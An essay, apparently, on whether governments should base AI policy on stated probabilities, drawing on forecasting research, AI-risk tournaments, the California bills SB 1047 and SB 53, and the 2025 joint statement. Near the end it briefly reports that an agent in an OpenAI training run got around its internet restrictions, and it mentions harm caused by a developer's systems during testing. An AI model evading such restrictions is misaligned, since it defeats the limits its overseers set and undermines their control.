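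Friedman and colleagues leave open whether participants thought harder about the risks or just disliked basing a decision on numbers. Support may have fallen partly because participants multiplied the probabilities. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are make a 52% chance of success, while "likely" and "very likely" sound much more promising. If so, the percentages helped people notice a low overall chance of success that the words had obscured. But the experiment had no right answer, and an official who waits for more information may wait too long.

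The result also doesn't support either side of the AI debate, because participants became more cautious about whatever action was proposed. A minister who reads percentages might hesitate over emergency laws as much as over the release of a powerful model.

To test the concern about translation, Friedman and colleagues asked people 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Thirty had known answers and five were forecasts. Some participants gave percentages, while others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly". The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a statement a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is true and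 0.81 if it is false.

Officials who gave percentages scored 14% worse on accuracy than those who chose phrases, and online participants scored 11% worse. The gap arose because people who used numbers were overconfident. Officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. For officials, the gap fell to 6% or 8% under two other methods of translating the phrases into numbers. It also came mainly from the weakest participants. Without the worst-scoring quarter of officials it was 5%, and among people who scored better than the median there was no significant difference.

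Training might remove much of the problem. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved participants' judgments. Practised forecasters also seem to put real information into their percentages. In the article that includes the Cuba story, Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the broad categories that phrases such as "likely" stand for, and this made the forecasts less accurate. An AI adviser who gives a percentage for the first time may therefore do worse than one who says "unlikely", but a practised adviser may do better.

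### Scenarios against forecasts

Supporters of forecast-free policies often say that scenarios help people plan better than predictions do. In 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning, but for decades there was little evidence that it changed managers' judgments. Phadnis (2017) searched extensively and found only three experiments on the subject, all with students. Two tested whether scenarios affected people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

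*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios and forecasts directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone could explore a large range of strategies on a computer, but one group saw the uncertainty as forecasts and the other as a set of scenarios. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose one that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

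Whether participants chose better depends on what the experimenters count as a good choice. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Climate Systems Research's description of the project behind the experiment, describes a plan to measure how often people made the "right" decision. Choosing a robust strategy raises expected loss if the forecast is good and lowers it if the forecast is bad. In the invented example, an official who gives the short case 2%, the medium case 10% and the long case 88% has an expected loss of 7.8 points for Watch and 10.2 for Build. If a set of scenarios draws her attention to the 100 points that Watch loses in the short case, she may choose Build. That raises her expected loss by 2.4 points if her forecast was right, but lowers it by 6.4 points if the correct forecast was 10%, 30% and 60%.

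The experiment is therefore better evidence that scenarios change decisions than that they improve them. It suggests that the way analysts display uncertainty can, alone, make people give bad futures more influence, without anyone stating a probability.

Researchers find it harder to run such comparisons with people who make these decisions for a living. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes four workshops that RAND held with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in California to learn how scientists should present uncertain climate information to water-supply planners. The agency serves about 800,000 people (Lempert, 2008, *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*). RAND could watch how real managers responded, which isn't possible in an experiment with an imaginary fishery. But the workshops involved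 one agency with no comparison group, and nobody will know for decades whether its reservoirs and pipes suited the climate they got.

### What happened when forecasters argued about AI

None of these studies concerned AI. The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. For several months, AI experts, superforecasters and others estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

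Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the forecasters' written reasons and found little beyond the speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. Most forecasters had no quantitative model.

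In 2024, the institute published a follow-up on the causes of the disagreement, with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works, such as how quickly societies change.

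When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. The two sides were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great damage than on whether it would do so this century. They would not have learned this by arguing over whether the danger was "serious". The exercise improved everyone's understanding of the disagreement, though it hardly changed anyone's estimate.

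A stated number can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave participants examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

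The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to base an uncertain estimate on the first number that comes to mind. Percentages draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the lightning example draws them towards tiny odds. The respondents were members of the public, and experts who have thought about the subject for years would probably give steadier estimates. But anchoring is also a risk for officials who work backwards from a policy. If an official asks her advisers whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 1%, that figure may anchor their answers. An adviser asked about one in a million instead might honestly give a different estimate of the same danger. She could guard against this by collecting estimates in more than one format before she reveals the break-even probability.

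Readers also differ in how they interpret a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would reserve the term for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They take this as a sign that putting numbers on vague fears gives them false precision, and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. But the example can also support stating probabilities, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she thought the danger was enormous by their standards.

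### Grading the forecasts that come due

People who work in forecasting often argue that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, since anyone can grade them once the outcome is known, while nobody can grade hidden ones. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". That day, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance at 45%, and two weeks later at 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. Biden's phrase would have been defensible whatever happened. A single forecast of 45% can't be proved right or wrong either, but readers can check whether the events to which Metaculus gives 45% happen about 45% of the time.

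People who forecast AI progress have started to build up a record of this kind. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in 2035, and the median AI expert predicted 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its standing panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. This agrees with Todd's comparison, in which superforecasters underestimated the pace most.

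These grades affect how much weight an official should give each group. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who used the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had outperformed subject experts in earlier research. The experts have since done better than the superforecasters at predicting the speed of AI progress. That is a reason to trust the experts more about timelines, but only a weak reason to trust their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction, which also depends on how AI systems behave and how governments respond.

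In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the events that *AI 2027* had described for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as the scenario suggested. The group still moved its dates earlier in its April update. Forecasters who grade their own work can choose flattering tests, although a group doing that would probably not have published a figure of 65%. An official who believed the original scenario could use the result to revise her plans, which she couldn't have done if the project had only warned that AI would advance "very quickly".

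Forecasters can be graded only on questions with clear answers, and the clearest questions aren't always the useful ones. In 2024, the Metaculus forecast, drawn from more than 1,300 people, put the chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with it but saw little policy significance in it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say they would support making the transition to AGI a global priority if they believed the 96% for a fuller kind of parity. Friedman (2025) points out a similar difficulty in national security, where people often disagree about whether an operation succeeded, which makes it hard to tell whether its planners were too optimistic.

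Starting from scenarios can keep the questions relevant. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. Analysts identify the developments that matter most to a policy and are hardest to predict, because forecasts of these help decision makers most. RAND and Metaculus tried the method on how the arrival of desktop AI agents would change the field. A policy team might similarly write a scenario in which AI automates most office work, then ask forecasters how likely it is that a certain share of call centres will close by a certain date.

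### Why catastrophe estimates are harder to grade

A long record of forecasts can show whether someone is good at predicting elections or benchmark scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show whether she exaggerates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% for any event less likely than that. They find that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of finishing with the better record under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

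Let ε be the lowest probability G will give, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ on only a share ε of the events. F's average advantage in the Brier score is roughly ε² on those events and roughly ε³, or one in a million, over all events. Luck changes the score on each event by far more than that. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to detect the advantage is proportional to 1/ε⁶. For the logarithmic score it is proportional to 1/ε⁴.

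These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events, which makes F's small advantage hard to distinguish from luck. Real tournaments can have both forecast the same events. F and G would then give identical answers on 99% of the events, and most of the luck would cancel out. A judge can do better still by looking only at the events to which G gave exactly 1%. The next table repeats the calculation for those cases.

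| What the judge compares | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events for F and G | about 1 trillion | about 100 million |
| The same events for both | about 80,000 | about 110,000 |
| Only the events G put at 1% | about 800 | about 1,100 |

Forecasters could realistically predict a thousand rare events, such as bankruptcies, coups, bridge collapses and dam failures, over a few years. A judge would then learn which forecasters routinely exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

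Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a track record can't validate forecasts of extinction from AI. That would take many events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for skill at forecasting one to carry over to the other, and coups and bridge collapses are not similar enough. They compare this to someone with an excellent record of calling elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record is no reason to believe the announcement. The dates by which extinction forecasts could be checked are also too distant to help with decisions now, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to grade the forecasts.

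The 2022 tournament tried to get around the long wait by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers had tested this approach, called reciprocal scoring, on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies and found it as good as ordinary scoring. It works if people who think harder get closer to the truth and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for forecasts of human extinction from AI. The institute has now published the medians, 3% and 0.38%, so future forecasters could earn their reward by staying close to one of them, and their estimates might converge without any new evidence.

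They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they say that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. More exactly, the best strategy is to report the average. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should answer about 0.5%, which looks alarmist next to the lower figure. But an official comparing the expected losses of her options needs that average too, so the incentive doesn't bias her calculation.

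Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI milestones, and think such forecasts could help governments prepare for economic disruption. Some decisions that seem to require a catastrophe estimate depend at least partly on milestones. For instance, the official planning the programme to protect power grids only had to judge whether a four-month doubling time was more than 8% likely. Forecasters can give her a probability for that, and within a year or two she can check it against what AI systems can do.

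## Whether stated probabilities reopen the dispute over timelines

If a government publishes its probability estimate for when very capable AI will arrive, even an accurate one, everyone who disagrees with it gains a reason to oppose the policy, including people who would otherwise have voted for it. The case for leaving the estimate out draws on a theory of how people with incompatible beliefs govern together.

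### Agreeing on an action but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the theory to explain how judges with opposed philosophies decide cases together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that they agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave the underlying principle unsettled. If they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. One judge may think prison exists to deter crime and another that it exists to punish wrongdoing, but both can accept four years for a particular robbery because earlier courts gave four years for similar ones. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

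In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein suggests that incompletely theorized agreements also matter outside the law, especially in democratic discussion. For example, during the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

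The invented choice between Watch, Build and Emergency shows how this could work for AI. If the medium case is left out, Build is best for anyone who puts the probability of the short case between 13% and 52%. Two members of parliament, one at 15% and the other at 50%, can both vote for Build without knowing each other's figure. If the government adds a preamble to the law that puts the probability at 35%, both members still prefer Build, but each has to vote for a statement she thinks is false.

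The stated probability may also be used to justify later laws. A year later, somebody might propose a licensing law that is worthwhile only if the short case has a probability above 30%. Its supporters can quote the 35% in the preamble, so the member who put the probability at 15% has helped to justify a law she opposes. She could have foreseen this and voted against Build to keep the 35% out of the law. A narrow reason, such as "inspectors find faults that companies miss", would commit her to much less.

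Sunstein's judges do give reasons, however, which other people can test. A government that follows his advice should still explain what its inspectors will do and why that will help. The theory also works better for verdicts than for amounts. Two judges can agree to convict without agreeing about punishment in general, but two ministers who agree to fund safety research still have to settle on a sum. Their forecasts can lead them to disagree about it, even if neither mentions a forecast.

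### Whether a state may act on a disputed probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. In the 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they contrast this with publishing odds for the Kentucky Derby, which needs no explanation because readers are free to ignore the odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters usually extrapolate from a reference class, a group of similar past events, as insurers do when they price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters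 can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Those who have come closest to doing this for AI assume that AGI will need about as many computations as a human brain performs. That assumption is shaky, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of the AGI.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, is less pessimistic about forecasting unusual events. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as one of many failed negotiations, or as one of many withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than a Greek exit. They don't object to private companies using such forecasts, and they accept less rigorous justification for policies with lower stakes, such as preparing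 for job losses.

Their strictest standard applies to policies that limit freedom, which they say a state should not adopt on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their main example is restrictions on the open release of AI models, because the companies and users who would lose most are asked to make a sacrifice for a speculative benefit.

This argument is a reason not to adopt certain policies, though it is often taken as a reason to leave probabilities out of policy. If a ban makes sense only to someone who thinks catastrophe has at least a 5% chance, a government that passes it without mentioning the 5% is still limiting people's freedom on the basis of a belief they can reasonably reject. It has also made that belief harder to find and dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the method and evidence behind each forecast they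 publish, not to keep quiet.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. They explain in a footnote that they examine why forecasters might exaggerate AI risk more closely than why they might underestimate it, because advocates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. If people someday used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those examined just as closely.

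In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a government intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. They cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

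The burden of proof in criminal law can be put into numbers. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Anyone who takes the ratio literally should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. A government that applied the same ratio to AI would restrict a model only if it was at least 91% likely to be dangerous. That threshold is right only if a needless restriction is ten times as bad as failing to impose a needed one, which is plausible for a model that might help with petty fraud but very hard to defend for one that might help someone start a pandemic.

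People who want restrictions can also apply the principle of reasonable rejection to developers. A company that releases a dangerous model because it believes the model is safe exposes others to a risk they never accepted, and they can reasonably reject that belief too. Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that criminals would cause the harm and the developer only makes the tool, but that doesn't cover harm that a developer's own systems cause during testing, as happened in 2026. In that case, whoever controls the system has to justify the risk, so the burden of proof depends on the kind of danger as well as the kind of policy.

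Englander, who later outlined a method for finding decision thresholds, was the reader who asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether policies should also hold up if the risk is high. They had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. His comment, posted when the site was called AI Snake Oil, begins by asking how they can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He thought the unreliability of forecasts left open whether governments should restrict AI.

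Narayanan and Kapoor have an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. They expect restrictions to concentrate powerful models in a few vulnerable companies, which would support their claim about the direction of the effect.

Another reader of AI as Normal Technology wrote that preparing for one future often means doing worse in another, so any choice of priorities reflects a judgment of likelihood, even if the person choosing insists she is uncertain. This is too strong as a general claim, because some choices fit no forecast. But it identifies a real danger in leaving probabilities unstated. If officials can't agree on a forecast, they usually keep the existing policy. Where that policy is Watch, they have kept the option that is best only if the short case has a probability below 13%. Critics could easily attack an official who said she believed the probability was that low.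 If she says only that the evidence is too uncertain for action, they have no figure to challenge. A supporter of emergency laws can use maximin to avoid stating a probability in the same way.

### What climate researchers concluded about probabilities

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued that more research can worsen a political dispute by giving each side its own legitimate facts. His examples were disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and nuclear waste. Different disciplines also tend to align with different values. A geneticist may see a modified crop as a small, controlled change, while an ecologist looks at what happens after it escapes into a field. More research on both questions won't necessarily bring them together. Sarewitz concluded that people need to bring the underlying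 conflict of values into the open and settle it politically before science can help much.

AI has the same division. Someone who studies how quickly models improve and someone who studies how slowly companies change can look at the same year and expect different futures without either getting the facts wrong. Sarewitz's argument supports removing forecasts from the centre of the debate, but he still wanted the value judgments stated, and those are the losses in the invented table. His argument is strongest for the controversies he chose, which had all lasted a long time. Governments have settled other technical disputes partly by measurement, including the one over lead in petrol.

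In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) reviewed the arguments for and against giving probabilities to planners who must prepare for climate change, the difficulties of estimating them, and the methods researchers were using. They concluded that the question was unsettled, because the answer depends on the purpose of the analysis, its timescale and who is doing it. The greatest difficulty they found was that people respond to forecasts. A prediction of severe warming might lead governments to cut emissions, which would make the prediction wrong. Dessai and Hulme saw more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which give the chance of an outcome if people behave in a stated way.

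Malcolm Sharpe, who commented on the same essay as Englander, thinks this difficulty is worse for AI. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do, so astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. Climate researchers can describe a world without climate policy reasonably well. But companies make their AI systems more controllable partly to sell them, so Sharpe doubts that anyone can define a future in which AI develops without safety work. If he is right, a government that publishes "a 5% risk of catastrophe" hasn't said what precautions it assumes everyone will take. It could avoid most of the problem by comparing two specified policies, but it would still have to guess how companies would behave under each.

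Murphy (2008), in *Probabilities aren't so scary*, argued for giving planners probabilities. Modellers had worked hard for a decade and the range of their projections had barely changed, so planners who waited for precise predictions would wait a long time. The following year, the UK published probabilities for local climate changes up to 2100. These were more detailed than the underlying global model could reliably support, since climate scientists had confidence in such models mainly at the scale of continents. Such probabilities can mislead a reservoir engineer who treats them as known odds, like those in roulette.

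According to *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, this happens because decision makers do not distinguish between experts' judgments of probability and probabilities that researchers derive by fitting models to data. The paper recommends methods that keep the two separate. An AI agency could do this by reporting a measured trend in task length alongside an expert's guess about loss of control, without multiplying them together.

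### Two bills in California

California's legislators tried twice to regulate the most powerful AI models, and neither bill stated a forecast. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against an "unreasonable risk" that their models would cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors.

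Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how opposition to the bill formed. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of technological progress, many of whom thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. They found the justifications unconvincing because they did not accept "the bill's unstated premises". Leaving out the forecast therefore didn't prevent a dispute about it, because the opponents worked out roughly what the supporters believed and objected to that.

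SB 1047 set a numerical threshold for the severity of a harm but not for its likelihood. American courts have sometimes explained reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. By that formula, a developer would have had to take a $5 million precaution if it lowered the chance of a $500 million disaster by more than one percentage point. The bill would have left a judge or jury to decide the probability, likely after something had gone wrong.

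Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and again gives no probability. Legislators dropped the mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed this version.

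Neither bill stated a likelihood, so that omission can't explain why one passed and the other failed. The difference in cost probably explains more, since the second bill mostly requires companies to disclose information. But in the year between the bills, a group of experts convened by Newsom also published recommendations on transparency and incident reporting, and Congress considered and rejected a ban on state AI laws. With only two bills to compare, nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered.

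### The joint statement of 2025

A more direct test came from two groups that had argued in public. The AI Futures Project wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years, and called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to AI as Normal Technology, explained why it was hard to find a middle ground. In July 2025, some members of both groups spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

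That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which the two groups agreed and also recorded their disagreement about timelines. The three *AI 2027* contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, which they all defined as AI that does virtually everything people can do, at least as well as top humans and more cheaply. They said these dates had moved two to four years later since April. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

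Everyone nevertheless agreed that governments should require developers to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training, and that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They wanted more technical expertise in government and more research on aligning AI with human values. They also agreed that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for rapid, secret AI progress inside a company. The statement therefore shows that people can publish forecasts that differ by decades and still agree on policy.

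The writers had favourable conditions, though, because they wanted to find common ground and nobody had to vote, pay or win an election. Their list doesn't include a pause in AI development, licences for developers, or limits on open models, the measures on which their forecasts would matter most. All of them favour alignment research, but the two groups would presumably divide a research budget very differently. The *AI 2027* contributors think alignment research will be extremely important because they expect other safeguards to fail against superhuman systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those other safeguards will help manage the effects of AI.

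The shared predictions in the statement, published by the magazine *Asterisk*, have held up less well than the shared policies. The group expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. A year after the statement, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone slowed development substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier prediction. None of the policies depended on that prediction, so the *AI 2027* contributors did not need to withdraw their support for audits when their dates changed.

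Both sides support transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, but their agreement didn't produce a law. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their 2026 essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action on these measures. They blame a national government in which many people can block a decision. Since both sides want the measures, their dispute over timelines can't be the main obstacle.

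### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. It gave no probability or date and committed the signatories to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed strongly with the statement but praised its bluntness, because the signatories had not presented their fears as numerical estimates.

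The calls made in 2026 were more demanding. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. He wrote that AI systems improving their successors "is starting to happen across the industry", a claim about the present, but other people at Anthropic had given forecasts. In May, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

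OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the need for pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. Neither company committed to a shared speed limit. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and they can leave it without legal penalty.

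The companies thus agreed on inspection, which the joint statement also supported, but not on the expensive part, a slower pace. Their executives broadly agreed about the danger, so the obstacle was at least partly competition. Each company loses by slowing down alone, whatever it thinks about timelines. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

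OpenAI did make a large sacrifice that September, without any agreed forecast. It paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. The observed failure persuaded the company to pause after months of argument about future failures had not. This is encouraging for if-then commitments, although they depend on the warning coming from a failure small enough to survive.

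### Options between silence and a published forecast

A government could publish the break-even probabilities and let readers supply their own forecast. For Build, the preamble would say that the programme is the best of the three options for anyone who puts the probability of the short case between 13% and 52%. Members who put it at 15% and 50% could both honestly vote for that sentence, and nobody could later quote it as an official estimate. A member who put it at 5% would learn that Build isn't the best option by her own forecast, so the government might lose a vote it would have won by not publishing the range.

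Legislators could do the same for a reporting law like SB 53. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers each spend $2 million a year on compliance and that the reports make a disaster 10% less likely. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the law pays for itself only if the annual chance of one is at least 20%. If it would cost $1 trillion, a chance of 0.02% is enough. Publishing both figures would show that the case for the law rests mainly on very large disasters, or on benefits unrelated to disasters. Opponents would probably dispute the 10%, and debating that figure in a hearing would be more useful than debating the date of AGI.

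Publishing a range works only if people can compare it with the thresholds. Under Englander's method, a range that lies between two thresholds settles the choice. If the range crosses a threshold, officials who publish it and then choose Build have used another rule, and they should name it. The ends of the range also depend on whom the officials ask. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also point out that many AI researchers chose the field because they believed AI could change the world.

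Officials could also state their weights inside the agency and review them on a schedule. The US Federal Reserve does something similar with interest rates. Four times a year it publishes each policymaker's projection without a name attached, and it releases full transcripts of its meetings about five years later. Its members often disagree publicly about the economy and still set a single rate by vote. They have advantages an AI agency would lack, including frequent data to test their forecasts and a settled voting procedure. Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, sees stated probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and to predictions in words, so an agency could keep its scenarios.

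A schedule is easier to follow if officials write down beforehand what would change their minds. An agency that puts the probability of AI coming soon at 30% should choose Build. It should switch to Emergency only on evidence at least 2.5 times as likely if AI is coming soon as if it isn't, and to Watch only on evidence at least 2.9 times as likely if AI isn't coming soon as if it is. If the agency hasn't recorded its starting probability, an official who wants to keep the current policy can dismiss each new piece of evidence as too weak, and nobody will notice when several weak pieces together justify a switch.

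An agency that kept its weights confidential could set a budget or a staffing plan without a public fight over timelines, and auditors and legislative committees could still examine the weights in confidence. But confidentiality would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's condition for a policy that limits freedom, because the people it restricts must be able to see the reasons and reject them. A government that wants to ban the release of a model would have to publish at least the odds at which the ban is worthwhile, and explain why it thinks the actual odds are higher.
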